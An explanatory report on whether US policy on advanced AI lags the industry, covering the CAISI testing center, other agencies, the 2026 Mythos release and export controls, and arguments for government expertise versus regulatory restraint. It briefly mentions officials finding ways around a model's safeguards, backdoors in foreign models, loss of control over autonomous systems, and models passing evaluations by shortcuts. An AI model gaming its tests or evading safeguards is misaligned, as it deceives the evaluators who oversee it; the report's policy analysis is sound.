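# Whether US policy on advanced AI has fallen behind the industry, and how governments can gain the technical expertise to catch up

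## Who handles advanced AI in the US government, and what "falling behind" can mean

US policy on advanced AI consists of the laws, executive orders, government tests and voluntary agreements through which the federal government deals with the most capable AI systems. Private companies build those systems. Government agencies buy them, test some of them before public release, and twice in 2026 held new ones back, but they build nothing comparable and employ few people who could. People disagree about whether policy has fallen behind the industry, partly because those who say something is lagging often mean different things by it.

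A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a letter. A frontier model may look ordinary a year after its release, which makes it hard to write a legal definition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft bill from June of that year, leaves the government's own testing center to define a "covered frontier system" and to revise the definition as it sees fit.

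An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The testers choose a task, such as finding an exploitable flaw in software, give the model the tools it would need, run it repeatedly and score the results. Testing is necessary because engineers train a model on very large amounts of data, and nobody can tell from its design what it can do.

The company that trains a model can test it first and decides who else may test it before release. Even after release, outsiders know much less about the model than the developer does, a gap economists call an information asymmetry. The public version has safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, so testers can learn little from those refusals about what the model is able to do. To find out, they need a version without the safeguards, which only the developer can supply. Developers often give the government such a version,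 according to NIST's May 2026 notice *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the testing center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but it had access to unreleased models only with the developers' consent. The center doesn't need consent to test open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. It could assess GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released this way in June 2026, without asking Z.ai.

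### A testing center with three names

The center dates from the Biden administration. In autumn 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that combined reporting requirements with voluntary measures, as the U.S. Department of Commerce explained in *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities*. Later that week, the department announced a US AI Safety Institute, to be housed within its measurement and standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute was to evaluate the most advanced models, develop standards for testing them and work with its British counterpart, according to the department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023).

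In June 2025 President Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In a Commerce Department statement, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He directed the staff to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and resist burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. The center stayed inside NIST, and its work changed less than the rhetoric suggested. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has worked to put the center into law, said at a later hearing that it had kept "many of the same functions" under both administrations, MeriTalk reported. He said it would be unhealthy for every new administration to start a new agency.

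The third name came with a change of vocabulary across the executive branch. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers whatever federal statute already defines as AI, and existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

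CAISI accordingly became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The duties on NIST's CAISSI page match Lutnick's June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The House bill would give the center a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, whose initials are also CAISI. Below, CAISI refers to the center under any of its names.

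CAISI has not been a regulator under any of these names. Its staff cannot make a company hand over a model, postpone a release or fix a flaw. Developers voluntarily agree to let them test models, and they report back what they find. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements of this kind in May 2026. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that CAISI's duties also have no statute of their own. A commerce secretary wrote the current list, and a later one could change it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would establish the center in law but expressly deny it any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. It would also bar federal, state and local governments from using what a company tells CAISI to regulate that company.

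*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press article carried by ABC News, contrasts the government's approach to AI with its approach to car safety. Staff at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash cars into walls, publish the data and then set national standards that manufacturers must meet. For AI, the government has largely trusted the industry to police itself. CAISI had an allocation of $10 million a year and no permanent head at the time.

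### The other agencies

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, writes voluntary guidelines and technical standards for companies. NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes its wider AI work, which includes CAISI and research in NIST's own laboratories. The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, administers export controls. Unlike CAISI, it has the legal power to stop a company from supplying its product to foreigners.

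The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. Its staff know how to hack systems and how to defend them, which is useful when the worry about an AI model is that it can break into networks.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president and drafts policy. Its director, Michael Kratsios, is also the president's science adviser. Trump's September order gave him 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence (SI) to Congress, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

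The Office of Personnel Management plays a less obvious part. It oversees the civil service's hiring and pay rules, which affect how quickly an agency can hire a machine-learning engineer and how closely it can match a company's salary.

Congress can change all of these arrangements, but funding a program usually takes two steps. An authorization permits the program and may cap its spending, and an appropriation provides the money. A center can therefore have a large authorization but very little money. As of June 2025, Congress had passed a number of targeted provisions on AI but no law creating broad powers to regulate it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

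Trump acknowledged in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that the many offices involved need coordination, and in October 2026 he announced a Super Intelligence Force to provide it. Four officials lead it: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, where the government's model testers work.

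### Four meanings of "lagging"

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic showed a preview of its Mythos model to a small group of industry partners, and it released the finished version two months later. By contrast, under the House bill, CAISI would have 180 days after enactment just to publish its definition of the systems it covers.

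Legislators have long dealt with the pacing problem by writing statutes in general terms and leaving an agency to fill in the details and keep them current. The House drafters did this with the term "covered frontier system". But the method works only if the agency has staff who can work out the details and others are required to take them into account, so complaints about slow laws quickly become complaints about the agency's staff or power.

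"Policy is lagging" can mean at least four things. The most literal is that rules come late, so a model with some dangerous new ability is already in use before any law or order deals with it. One can check this by comparing dates. It can also mean that officials know too little because the companies hold the relevant facts. A third meaning is that agencies lack specialists, and the evidence for this would be headcounts, vacancies and pay scales. Finally, some critics mean that agencies have specialists who run tests, but nobody is obliged to act on the results.

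The US government could trail the country's own AI companies even if the United States builds the best models in the world, as Transformer assumes it does. Falling behind in any of these senses is therefore separate from falling behind China.

The four claims are easy to confuse because a government with one of these problems is likely to have others, but the problems need different remedies. Higher salaries don't help if no one reads the experts' reports, and a law requiring companies to hand over their models achieves little if no one in government can test them. Officials can also be well informed with hardly any in-house expertise if a contractor or a foreign institute does the testing for them, and they may learn little from a large expert staff if companies don't give it access to their models.

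The Mythos case in June 2026 shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false. On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released two closely related models. Fable 5 was available to the public, with limits on what it would discuss about hacking, biology and chemistry, while Mythos 5 was available only to trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern that Friday, the government ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national, including those it employed, from using either model. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), the order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

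Three days is not slow, and officials seem to have been informed, since by Chow's account they had reportedly found ways around the safeguards. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling such vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*). The government also had specialists. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and CAISI's head reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Yet the tests appear to have had little influence on the decision, which by this account came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

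Transformer's article relies partly on unnamed sources and is tentative about the testing itself, so this one case is not enough to judge CAISI's general standing. If the account is right, the government acted quickly on technical information and employed capable testers, but the testers had little influence. The rules were also late in a narrower sense, because no federal rule specified what Anthropic had to demonstrate before releasing such a model. Officials therefore had to improvise after the release with a law made for exports.

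People who want to change this state of affairs, or to leave it alone, hold roughly four views about what is missing.

Some people think the government has fallen behind because it lacks its own experts, and they favor something like the permanent agency of well-paid, nonpartisan technical staff that Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* describes. Others want the government to hold back until harms are clear. The vice president voiced a similar view in September 2026, preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. A third group would give the technical work to outside testers, either private auditors licensed by the government or a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which is a privately run laboratory under long-term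 government contract. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes one such center. Still others, including Transformer, believe CAISI already has much of the expertise it needs but needs more authority and independence.

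## The view that government has fallen behind and needs its own experts

Those who want the government to hire more specialists agree that the companies know what their models can do and that too few government employees have the job of finding out. They differ on why this matters, and would probably assign the same experts different work.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes the case on national security grounds. It wants officials to anticipate new AI capabilities and have plans ready for them. It lists questions that someone in government should be able to answer, such as how far American companies are ahead of Chinese ones and whether foreign models contain backdoors (hidden flaws that let an outsider in). IFP would give this work to CAISI and estimates the cost at $84 million a year or more.

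The Federation of American Scientists' mid-2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts public safety first. It cites tests that could not rule out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would help a novice make a biological weapon, and researchers' warnings that people could lose control of more autonomous systems. On this view, the danger is too great for companies' reports about themselves to replace an independent assessment. The memo proposes an enlarged center, "CAISI+", whose director could put warnings into the president's daily intelligence briefing and convene emergency meetings of senior security officials.

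*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, makes the case from the right for government expertise in AI. The institute, a think tank close to President Trump, has little interest in restraining the industry. It wants experts who can help American companies beat Chinese ones, get AI tools into federal offices faster, and spot regulations to repeal before they get in the way. Its main example is the strain that AI data centers now put on the power supply. The institute thinks a small office of analysts could have foreseen this years earlier and started deregulating. Samuel Hammond also writes of "national readiness" in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, a November 2026 post for the Foundation for American Innovation, another right-leaning group.

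These aims can conflict within one agency. The America First Policy Institute would make CAISI a "front door" through which companies ask the government for help, while the Federation of American Scientists wants a center that warns the president about those companies' products. The same staff could do both jobs, but their warnings could offend the developers they need to stay on good terms with for the first job.

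The America First Policy Institute also gives the most detailed account of why the government lacks technical experts. It says ordinary hiring rules are slow and rigid. Pay for almost all technical staff stops at about $250,000 even with bonuses, roughly half the industry median it gives for software engineers. Recruits from AI companies may also have to sell most of their shares. The institute says many technologists find government work frustrating and low in prestige, and it partly blames diversity programs for this.

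It proposes several ways to overcome these obstacles. Congress would help pay for the U.S. Tech Force, a program announced in December 2025 that places technologists in agencies for one or two years. A part-time reserve would let others work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private-sector jobs. Each agency head could also hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal rules on recruitment and pay.

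### A proposal from 2021

The idea predates CAISI. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build their own means of measuring AI. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, for instance about how well a system performs a task, and monitoring as repeating the measurement so that officials would notice changes.

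Whittlestone and Clark had in mind a precedent from 2019, when NIST published tests of more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found that performance differed significantly between demographic groups. They wanted governments to run tests like these continuously, and also to track which fields of AI research were advancing and who was using large amounts of computing power.

Contractors and academics could do part of the work, but the government would set the aims and keep the data. The authors expected in-house measurement to fit officials' decisions better and to leave the public sector with skilled people who could advise other departments. Without it, they predicted, new systems would "negatively surprise policymakers" and lead to hurried, badly informed lawmaking. They also said the plan could fail if a government set up a measurement body that had no real connection to the people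 making decisions.

The 2021 proposal called for much less access to AI systems than its successors. According to a footnote, governments would examine what any customer could buy and would not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. That would not have been enough to examine Mythos Preview, which ordinary customers could not buy. Current proposals depend on access to unreleased models.

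### Testing the argument

IFP argues that competition gives developers a motive to keep what they know about their models secret, and that what does become public tends to circulate among specialists outside government. Officials therefore depend on briefings, which are infrequent because few experts are available to give them, and which are usually general and sanitized. IFP says a government in this position will be caught by surprise or will overcorrect. Because companies have no commercial reason to supply the missing information, IFP concludes that a public team has to produce it.

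The point about secrecy holds for unreleased models. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. It proposes requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, and protecting employees who speak up. Hiring experts would help the government understand such reports but would not make companies submit them.

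The America First Policy Institute's electricity example also has little to do with secrecy. The institute itself says that published research made AI's energy demands predictable by 2022, and it names Epoch AI, a private research group, as a model for its proposed office. The government lacked someone whose job was to read that research and warn the right people, which analysts could do without seeing unreleased AI models.

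The complaint about briefings is harder to check, since IFP gives no figures for how many take place or what they leave out. Its example of an unanswered question is whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have flaws an attacker could exploit. A company briefing would probably not settle that, because the answer depends on how the government has set up its own systems.

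The market supplies more than the argument suggests. IFP acknowledges that industry is already good at testing general capabilities and would assign few government staff to it. Buyers want to know how well a model writes software, so companies have a strong incentive to test this and advertise the result. They have less incentive, and often no legal means, to run tests that draw on nuclear weapons secrets or intelligence about Chinese laboratories. The argument is convincing for this narrower set of tests, but it doesn't show that the people who run them must be government employees, since the government could pay contractors with security clearances.

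The remaining claim, that an uninformed government will be surprised or overreact, is difficult to refute as stated, because a slow response and a drastic one both seem to confirm it. Testing it requires a case in which one can see who knew what.

### The Mythos release in spring 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from general release because it was so good at breaking into software. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple,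 Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organizations so they could repair their software before other models caught up.

That day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury at short notice to warn them. The group included the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said on television that Friday that there was "definitely a sense of urgency".

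According to IFP, the White House hastily assembled an interagency task force. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that Vice President JD Vance, who had championed deregulation, grew more worried after a briefing on the model and held a call with the heads of the leading AI companies. By then, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was leading the response from an office in the White House.

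Meanwhile the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power plants, banks and federal networks from hackers, did not have the model. Two weeks after the announcement, the National Security Agency was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA did not get full access until June, about two months after the launch. Even then, Cairncross's office had not given the agency clear parameters for using the model, an official said in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

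Technology chiefs at other agencies were also waiting. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) reports that some complained they were "arbitrarily blocked" from using the model, and one said that nobody had briefed them. With no guidance from the White House, Anthropic itself briefed them in early May. This part of the episode fits IFP's description well, since officials were learning about a product from the company that made it.

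### Expertise, access and coordination

Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic said it had briefed CISA and CAISI before the launch and offered to help the government evaluate the model. It was unclear at the time whether the government had accepted. If the company's account is accurate, CISA had heard about the model's abilities before the launch and still went without it for two months.

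A political dispute explains the delay better than a lack of experts does. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump had told every federal agency to stop using its products. A judge had ruled against these measures, but the litigation continued, and officials treated the subject as a "hot potato", according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). More engineers at CISA could not have settled the dispute. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, used the model anyway.

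Officials also clashed over their responsibilities. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported, citing anonymous officials, that Bessent and Cairncross disagreed about who was in charge of what, and that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure. Cairncross had told senators at his confirmation hearing that he had no technical background in cybersecurity. But Bessent had come to government from finance, so technical training hardly explains why he took the threat more seriously.

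*AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) considers both explanations. Frazier suggests that the president hire more experts into Cairncross's office, which has about 85 staff, to make up for any gaps in the director's knowledge. But most of his recommendations concern the office's power. Congress gave the office many duties but little authority of its own, and Frazier recommends that Congress give the director primary responsibility for national cyber strategy in law.

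Experts could still have helped the government prepare before April. IFP notes that people had warned for more than a year that models were nearing this level of hacking ability. A competent team could have used that year to decide which agencies should get such a model first and how to pass its findings to water companies and hospitals. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark had suggested that a government might respond to rapid progress in AI hacking by spending more on cyber defense. In the year before Mythos, the administration did the opposite at CISA, which lost more than a third of its workforce.

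Specialists would also have mattered once an agency had the model. One person told Defense One that access is "not some magical silver bullet", because staff must confirm each flaw the model reports and decide what to do about it. So a shortage of specialists probably weakened the government's preparation and its ability to use the model, but the two-month wait resulted mainly from failures of access and coordination.

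The evidence for overreaction is weaker. On May 6 Hassett said the White House was studying an order under which developers would release models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". That evening Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, emphasized deploying the best and safest technology rapidly, according to Axios' *Behind Washington's AI safety pivot* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) treated this as panic and argued that an administration frightened by each new model has no policy at all.

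Yet specialists disagreed. Some dismissed the alarm over Mythos as premature, as Frazier notes. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Platformer that defenders had perhaps six months before freely available models could find bugs as well as Mythos. Although he took the danger seriously, he organized a letter protesting the government's restrictions on Mythos's successor in June, which nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). In-house experts could have told officials what the model could do, but the officials would still have had to choose a policy.

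### Would the experts stay current and independent?

One objection to hiring experts from industry is that their knowledge soon goes out of date. Engineers who leave a frontier developer immediately lose access to its unreleased work, and within a year or two the models they know best may no longer be in use. The America First Policy Institute agrees that knowledge dates quickly, remarking that "every month brings a new best model". The one- and two-year terms it proposes would bring in people with fresh knowledge, though they may spend months of that time getting a security clearance and learning how an agency works.

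Staff can also keep up by testing new models. CAISI's evaluators see unreleased systems from several competing developers, which an employee of any one company does not. Some skills also go out of date slowly, such as designing a fair test or noticing that a model passed one by a shortcut. IFP even expects a good set of tests to last many years without major changes, which seems optimistic because models improve quickly and a test that every new model passes no longer helps evaluators tell them apart.

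The other objection is that people who have spent their careers at AI companies may share those companies' assumptions about which risks matter and how much regulation is reasonable, even if nobody asks them for a favor. Whittlestone and Clark worried that industry would take control of the standards for AI and end up judging its own work, and Clark himself worked for a developer. The bias could also favor stricter regulation. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that suited it. An official who shared that suspicion would expect the company's former employees to exaggerate the dangers.

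If the government refused to hire people from AI companies, the companies would still influence policy, because officials would have only the companies' briefings to rely on. A former employee can at least tell when a briefing leaves out the important question. An agency can also recruit from several rival companies and from universities, as CAISI has done, and require its staff to sell their shares.

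Some ways of keeping officials' knowledge current make the problem of loyalty worse, however. An official who expects to return to industry in eighteen months has a reason not to antagonize future employers. The America First Policy Institute's part-time reservists would keep their company jobs, so an engineer employed by one developer might examine a competitor's unreleased model. Developers hand over those models voluntarily, so they could stop doing so.

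## The view that government should hold back until harms are clear

People who want more government experts usually assume that officials should be ready to act early. Others think the government should wait until a technology has done harm that people can point to, and they don't regard the short list of federal AI rules as a failure to keep up. Some even welcome the pacing problem. Adam Thierer writes in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) that for the writer Larry Downes, who described the problem in a 2009 book, it was more like a "pacing benefit".

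Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued for what he calls permissionless innovation. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, this means that people may develop and sell a new technology without government permission unless it poses a concrete near-term threat, and that specific laws deal with specific abuses. Thierer contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which developers must prove a product harmless before offering it.

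Advocates of this kind of restraint still want Congress to act. Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, urged a House subcommittee to override state laws on frontier models promptly, when more than 1,000 AI bills were pending nationwide. He was also open to federal transparency requirements and narrow liability rules. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees an opening for light-touch legislation after the November midterm elections. They oppose measures closer to the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), that bill would pause AI development indefinitely and create a cabinet department to control the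 technology, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations.

### Early rules and poor information

Regulators who act early have to guess what will go wrong, and they have sometimes guessed badly. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) recounts that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) compares that law unfavorably with the government's hands-off approach to the early internet. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law-review article that cites Thierer, argues that the instinct to legislate on new technology is usually stronger than the justification for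 it.

A bad guess matters more because lawmakers can't easily correct it. Winter and Bullock, who think advanced AI will eventually need some regulation, find that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. Compliance costs can also protect the largest companies, which can afford the paperwork when small competitors often can't.

Thierer's favorite cautionary example is nuclear power, which he says precautionary regulation has eliminated (R Street Institute, *Weekend Interview*). That is an exaggeration, but Winter and Bullock do think that barriers to cheap nuclear energy have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, instead treats civilian nuclear power as a success in managing risk, partly because engineers built several layers of safety into each plant. The rules may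 have made reactors very safe but too expensive to replace coal.

Colorado's AI law gives only partial support to the claim that early rules are hard to undo. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 while warning that it would create "a complex compliance regime". By September 2025, before the law had taken effect, the legislature had voted to delay it. Lawmakers can probably undo a rule most easily at that stage, before companies have reorganized around it.

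### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about it. At first, engineers can change a design cheaply and no industry depends on it, but nobody can predict its social effects. By the time the harms are apparent, businesses and customers rely on the technology, and changing it has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming".

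Both sides cite this dilemma. Advocates of restraint argue that an early rule is a guess if nobody can foresee the need for it, while advocates of early regulation argue that governments should step in while a technology is young, before they lose control of it. Thierer complains that many scholars use the dilemma to argue for this kind of preemptive control but seldom say what exactly the government should do. He expects societies to "muddle through", adapting to new technology as they have before. The Regulatory Review's article counters that waiting also shapes what happens, and compares it to letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up.

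Collingridge's reasoning can't settle the argument, since it implies that acting early and acting late both have drawbacks but doesn't establish which are worse. Experience with other technologies helps somewhat. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, regulation of environmental and safety hazards over the previous four decades often lagged and then caught up. For example, Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before they started cleaning them up.

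That record supports waiting under conditions that AI may not meet. Catching up worked because the damage did not suddenly become irreversible, and it worked best where people already understood how the harm came about, as with exhaust fumes. According to the article, risks were harder to manage when they came from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI models seem to fit that description. Some of the dangers are familiar, however, such as a flaw in a bank's software, which needs the same repair whether a person or a model discovers it.

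Thierer does allow for precaution in extreme cases, where a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". This test is very demanding if a harm must meet all five conditions. A pandemic started with a model's help would be catastrophic and irreversible, but nobody can currently show that it is highly probable. People who worry about such a pandemic would act at a much lower probability because the loss would be so large. Better information about AI would narrow this disagreement but not end it, because the disagreement is partly about how much a society should give up to prevent a disaster that will probably never happen.

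### The law that already exists

Advocates of restraint also argue that existing laws already apply to AI. Thierer told the subcommittee that every state has general laws it can use against real harms from AI. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which advised in 2024 that the state's consumer-protection, anti-discrimination and data-security laws apply to AI as they would in any other setting. Thierer wants states to punish harmful uses after they occur and not to regulate the development of models.

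David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, applies this reasoning to AI developers. He was the White House's "AI czar" until 2026, then became co-chairman of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In an interview that September, he argued that product liability should discipline AI companies and that the government should not set up an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks said he agreed with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden. Khan had written that companies releasing unsafe models could face civil or even criminal cases, according to a Chinese account of the interview (凤凰网, 2026, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*).

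Under product liability law, someone injured by a defective product can sue the company that made it. The risk of paying damages gives the company a reason to test the product and fix it before anyone is hurt. This approach is attractive when information is poor, because no official has to predict what will go wrong.

Existing law works less well when victims can't trace a loss to a particular model, when a criminal used the model to cause the harm, or when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. A plaintiff may also need technical evidence that only the developer holds. Existing law may therefore be inadequate even though it applies to AI.

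Relying on old statutes also does not guarantee that government will intervene lightly, as the export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed. A narrower rule written in advance might have interfered less with the company's business.

### The race with China

Sacks most wants to avoid "an FDA for AI", shorthand for a regime like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale in the United States. On June 8, 2026, he said America was only "six to nine months ahead of China" and could lose the race if it adopted such a regime, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, said shortly before leaving his post that Trump had no plans for a powerful central regulator (*Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026)).

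Supporters of waiting argue that later rules can address the harm some people suffer when government is slow, whereas burdening American developers unnecessarily may let a rival take a lead that the United States never recovers. Advocates of precaution also appeal to irreversible loss, but the loss they fear is a catastrophe.

In July Sacks saw a warning in the release of Kimi K3 by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, which means building what a website's users see. It cost roughly 40% less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, complaining about bans on data centers and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. He said permissionless innovation had won America the internet.

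Kimi K3 was good evidence that the American lead was small, but not that regulation had shrunk it, because the federal government had not adopted the approval system Sacks was warning against. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus agrees that China was closing the gap but denies that too much American regulation was the reason.

As a rough guide, by Sacks's own estimate of the lead, a year-long approval process would use up all of it, while a test that delayed a release by a week would use up very little. So the race argument is a strong objection to slow licensing, but not to quick tests. It also doesn't address dangers from abroad. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3, and American regulators cannot directly stop a Chinese company from doing that. If such a model helps hackers, holding back on regulation at home will not protect American hospitals.

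### Slow institutions as a reason to reform them

Another group of skeptics is easily mistaken for supporters of inaction. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), noting that even electricity was "normal" in their sense.

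Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the idea with medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Some enthusiasts ignore this and predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. Others treat the trials as the end of the discussion. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether people could redesign drug testing, and the institutions that regulate it, so that patients benefit sooner.

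Their chart of opinion has one axis for taking AI's potential seriously and another for taking these bottlenecks seriously. They place many AI executives in the corner that stresses potential and neglects bottlenecks. They put some of the industry's harshest critics there too, because those critics concentrate on slowing the technology itself. The opposite corner holds people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. The authors want more work that takes both potential and bottlenecks seriously, the combination that gives their essay its title.

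This leads them to differ from Thierer. They think institutions need "serious reforms", and they call resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected defense against AI's risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on making models behave well or keeping them from people who would misuse them. They grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal.

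However, slow organizations don't always give a government more time. Agencies that used Mythos needed staff to work through the flaws it reported, whereas an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. In that case, the defenders were the ones limited by how fast people could work, which strengthens the argument for resilience but makes waiting more dangerous.

### Who would notice the harm

Sacks told Fox Business that "we're open to evidence", but someone has to collect that evidence. A government can learn about some harms without AI specialists, because fraud victims complain to the police and journalists report on crashes. But it can't learn this way that an unreleased model would help someone make a weapon, because there are no victims yet. A government that waits for clear harm can manage with fewer inspectors and rule-writers, but it probably needs about as many testers as one that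 wants to intervene.

Several advocates of restraint still seem to accept that government needs technical expertise in AI. Thierer proposed that NIST and CAISI oversee the safety of frontier models, and said Congress could give them more authority and money to do it. He argued for keeping states out of the field partly on the grounds that their officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available in Washington. In a June 2025 Commerce Department statement, Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Yet he also told CAISI to develop evaluation methods with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies. The argument that the US must win the AI race also depends on measurement. By Marcus's account, one of Sacks's posts about American primacy was a reply to Lutnick in an exchange about a CAISI report.

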